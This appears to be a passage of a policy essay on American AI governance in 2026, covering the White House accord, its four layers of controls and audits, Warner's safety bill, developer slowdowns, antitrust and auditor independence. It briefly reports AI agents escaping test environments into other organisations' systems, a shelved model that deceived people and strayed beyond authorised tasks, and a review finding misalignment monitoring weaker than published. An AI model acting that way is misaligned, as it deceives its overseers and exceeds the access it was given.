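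There are sound reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could train a model to pass questions they had seen, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. Neither reason justifies withholding answers to the senators' questions about who decides and how to appeal. Even China's internet regulator published its draft rules on generative AI in 2023 and took comments for a month.

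### Fast decisions without a stable rule

The summer's events are evidence against the claim that governments cannot keep up with AI. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released its models. On that date, the EU's AI Office still could not fine developers of general-purpose models, five years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. American officials could move quickly because Congress had already given them broad powers in a law it passed four years before ChatGPT was released.

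But those powers came without a standard for using them on AI. Anthropic could not have known that this weakness would cost it 18 days of sales, and OpenAI could not plan a launch around a customer limit it learned of at the last moment. The public could not tell whether officials had stopped a serious danger or overreacted to a small one. A later president could also end the reviews as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting duty.

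Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Such a law could keep most of the speed by letting an agency suspend a release at once, if the agency applied a published standard, gave its reasons and allowed a prompt appeal. Lori Trahan, Obernolte's co-author, has also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes her argument that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

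## The White House accord of September 2026

During the summer, AI developers had dealt with federal officials one at a time, on terms the White House kept private. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a short public document with President Trump. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), and the same day he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

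Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The other two signers were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House pledges of 2023, did not sign the accord. Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computer systems.

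### Four layers of control

Under the one-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a wire story from the Indian agency ANI, uses "must" and "mandates" instead, but nobody can compel a signer to comply. The accord is a promise as well as advice, because the signers wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not a law required it.

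The first two columns below summarise the wording in that story and in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The third lists some decisions the accord leaves to each company.

| Layer | Task | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats; keep them from hacking | Which tests to run, and which results are unacceptable |
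| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems | How independent the team is of the people who build the models |
| External auditor or evaluator | Make its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, how often, and what they may see |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems get fixed | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

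The first layer applies during training, earlier than the reviews under Trump's June order, which concentrated on models nearly ready for release.

The second and third layers cover whether controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than whether they are good enough. Suppose a company tests each model with 200 questions about biological weapons and adds safeguards if the model answers more than half. An auditor could confirm that staff asked every question and added safeguards when the rule required it, without having to consider whether the questions were too easy or half was too high a threshold. Bear Stearns reported meeting its capital and liquidity requirements right up to its collapse.

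Some history supports the use of a board committee. The chief executive of the company that ran the Peach Bottom nuclear station left only after INPO took its criticism to the directors, though by then the regulator had shut the plant. A committee is also weaker where one person controls the company, as at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

### What the accord leaves out

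The accord sets no deadline or penalty, and companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. Görgen points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends. Illinois's law, by contrast, will require yearly audits and published reports from 2028.

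The signers also did not repeat the promise several of them made at Seoul in 2024 to hold back a model that was too dangerous. Under the accord, a committee of each company's board makes sure that problems get fixed, but the company does not have to stop anything in the meantime.

Trump said the companies would be policing each other, but the accord gives them few ways to do so. Each auditor reports to the company that hired it, so the company's rivals may never learn the results. By contrast, INPO reports every nuclear plant's grade to the heads of all the utilities. The signers agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Sharing audit results at those meetings would make the accord much stronger without any new law.

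According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The 2023 pledges, for example, included outside testing. The main additions seem to be a board committee and an outside check on each company's controls as well as on its models.

The signers wrote that, "over time", "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...". This commits none of them to support a bill, but it is useful to legislators, because a company that has called these steps critical to safety will find it awkward to argue later that they are unreasonable.

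Commentators were divided on the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that voluntary rules would need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

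### Trump's reasons

Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why technology leaders could be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (*Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, Roll Call, 2026).

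He also gave a more practical answer, that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner and colleagues). This is a real motive, since an accident could drive away a developer's customers and expose it to lawsuits. But the developer would bear only part of the damage. Steamboat owners also lost a valuable boat when a boiler burst, and they still kept the fires lit at landings. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, questioned that day whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (initial public offerings, or first sales of shares to the public) would put restraint ahead of their share price.

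Trump's main arguments were about growth and China. He promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and described AI as a race between the United States and China with no second place. Neither argument concerns how long Congress takes to write a law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president was just as direct about the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

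### Warner's bill

Earlier the same day Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, had tried to pass a binding law. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- put a safety plan in place;
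- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner called the request "as pared down as possible". In one respect it was milder than state law, because California already requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. The 45 days of access would have been a much bigger change, because Trump's June order gives officials up to 30 days with a model, and only if the developer agrees.

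Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state laws, spoke of the race with China, and warned Congress not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

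The warning about haste was fair, because the bill did not yet have a number. A senator who seeks unanimous consent for such a bill usually expects an objection and wants it on the record. The Senate never voted, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported the bill. Cruz also said he was working with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, wrote that day in The Washington Post that frontier models should go through compulsory testing before release.

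House Speaker Mike Johnson promised outside the White House that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation.

### Speed, deadlock or preference

How fast AI develops explains little of this outcome. The accord contains no technical detail that could go out of date, and three of its four layers have close counterparts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed less than eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. The act requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have an independent audit committee, and it requires most large ones to have an outside auditor check their internal controls over financial reporting.

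The pacing problem does apply to what the auditors would do. By 2002, accountants had decades of experience checking companies' books, but there are no settled standards for checking whether a model is under control. A detailed statute written now might well get those standards wrong, which is a reason to have an expert body write and revise them, as Warner's bill proposed. The accord leaves the problem to the companies, which have not solved it either.

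Deadlock better explains the lack of a statute. Cruz and the White House want a federal law to override state ones, and disagreement over whether federal law should do so had already helped defeat federal bills on privacy and recombinant DNA. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, made a milder case for waiting. He hoped Congress would first find out which rules the industry thought it could operate within, perhaps with some form of certification.

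Trump's own preference explains the voluntary accord better than speed or deadlock does. His party controlled both chambers of Congress, the Speaker was standing beside him, and at least two Republican senators said they wanted some kind of law. Trump asked Congress for AI legislation that day, but only to write the term "super intelligence" into law. Congress might have failed to agree on the four layers even if he had asked it to make them law, but he showed no sign of wanting them to be compulsory.

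### Two companies slow down

The day before the signing, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

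This was real restraint, because the product was finished and no law forbade its release, but it ended in November, when OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a model had passed. The company was also under pressure at the time. California's attorney general subpoenaed it the day after the news broke. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first hacked anyone else's systems.

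Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said it would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

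The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model of how AI research speeds up, but a small delay is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. Anthropic's safety work during the six weeks may do more good than the delay itself.

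### Why executives ask for a law

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). In essays published in September and November, Amodei went much further and argued for slowing the most advanced AI. The second essay also called for a law on testing, audits and the pace of development.

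Competition can make it rational for a chief executive to ask for limits on the company's own business. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend two months testing a new model. The table shows one developer's profit in billions of dollars, using made-up figures.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 4 |
| Developer releases at once | 13 | 8 |

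The developer earns more by releasing at once, whether the rival tests (13 instead of 10) or releases (8 instead of 4). The rival faces the same choice, so both release, and each earns only 8 because accidents and public anger hurt the whole industry. A law that makes both test would raise each one's earnings to 10. Without it, neither can safely test on its own, because it would earn only 4 if the other released. Some western steamboat owners seem to have wanted the government to license engineers for a similar reason.

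The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that these figures are too bleak. Companies sometimes hold back on their own, but so far only for weeks.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, calls this regulatory capture, meaning that a company uses regulation to serve its own interests. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, large developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. A limit on pace could also help whichever companies are ahead when it begins, because others would find it harder to overtake them.

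The concern is reasonable, since European privacy rules strengthened Google's position. But a law's effect depends on what it contains, so legislators can judge a bill by whom it burdens, even if Anthropic's motives are mixed. The main duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect. A law on the pace of the most advanced AI would bind Anthropic before almost anyone else.

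Sacks had no such complaint about the accord. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. But Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted the accord's principles. The same six companies are to meet regularly to write further standards. Smaller developers are not included in those meetings and have no public comment period in which to object.

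### Restraint and antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, which is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

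The claim looks difficult to prove. Executives may reach the same opinion without agreeing to act on it, and each company may lawfully delay its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic also both released new models in November, which would be surprising if they had agreed to hold back. An explicit agreement would carry much more legal risk. In 1978 engineers defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, so companies cannot use safety to justify restricting competition unless Congress allows it.

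Trump's signature on the accord does not remove the antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that approval by government officials gives companies no immunity. The risk from the accord itself is fairly low. Its signers agreed to check their models and discuss standards, which industries do routinely, and did not agree to limit how many models they release or how quickly. They would risk violating antitrust law if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pause or to punish a member that ignored the standards. Antitrust law limited the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in the same way.

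Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety together. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

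A statute would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. An executive who favours a slower pace therefore has another reason to prefer legislation to a pledge.

### Ten weeks after the signing

Trump said on 29 September that he would name someone to oversee the accord within days, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The task force is the closest thing so far to the promised overseer, but the accord does not require companies to show Clayton an audit and gives the task force no power over a company that skips one.

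By early December none of the six companies appears to have published an auditor's report under the accord. This doesn't mean much after only ten weeks, because an audit of controls often covers several months of operation. The bigger problem is that outsiders may never be able to tell who has complied, since a company can stay silent whether it hires a demanding auditor or none at all.

On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies made a second set of promises when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with France, Canada and four other countries. The promises cover outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they include no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

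Much of the detailed comment on the accord has come from firms that sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which offers AI assessments, and discloses this interest in an article arguing that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones. The accounting firm EY has published advice for boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

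These firms would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, and Desai recommends minimum qualifications and accreditation where appropriate. Her main criticism is still sound. One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then audits them. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned most such combinations and set up a public board to inspect auditors. The accord includes neither a ban nor an inspection board.

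Desai also warns that assurance firms know how to examine a company's procedures and technical evaluators understand how models behave, but that neither skill is enough alone. The accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", so it can pick whichever is less likely to find its weak points.

An outside evaluation published in October suggests what good outside review can add, although it was not presented as part of the accord. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR's reviewers concluded that the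 company's monitoring was probably weaker than the published evidence suggested.
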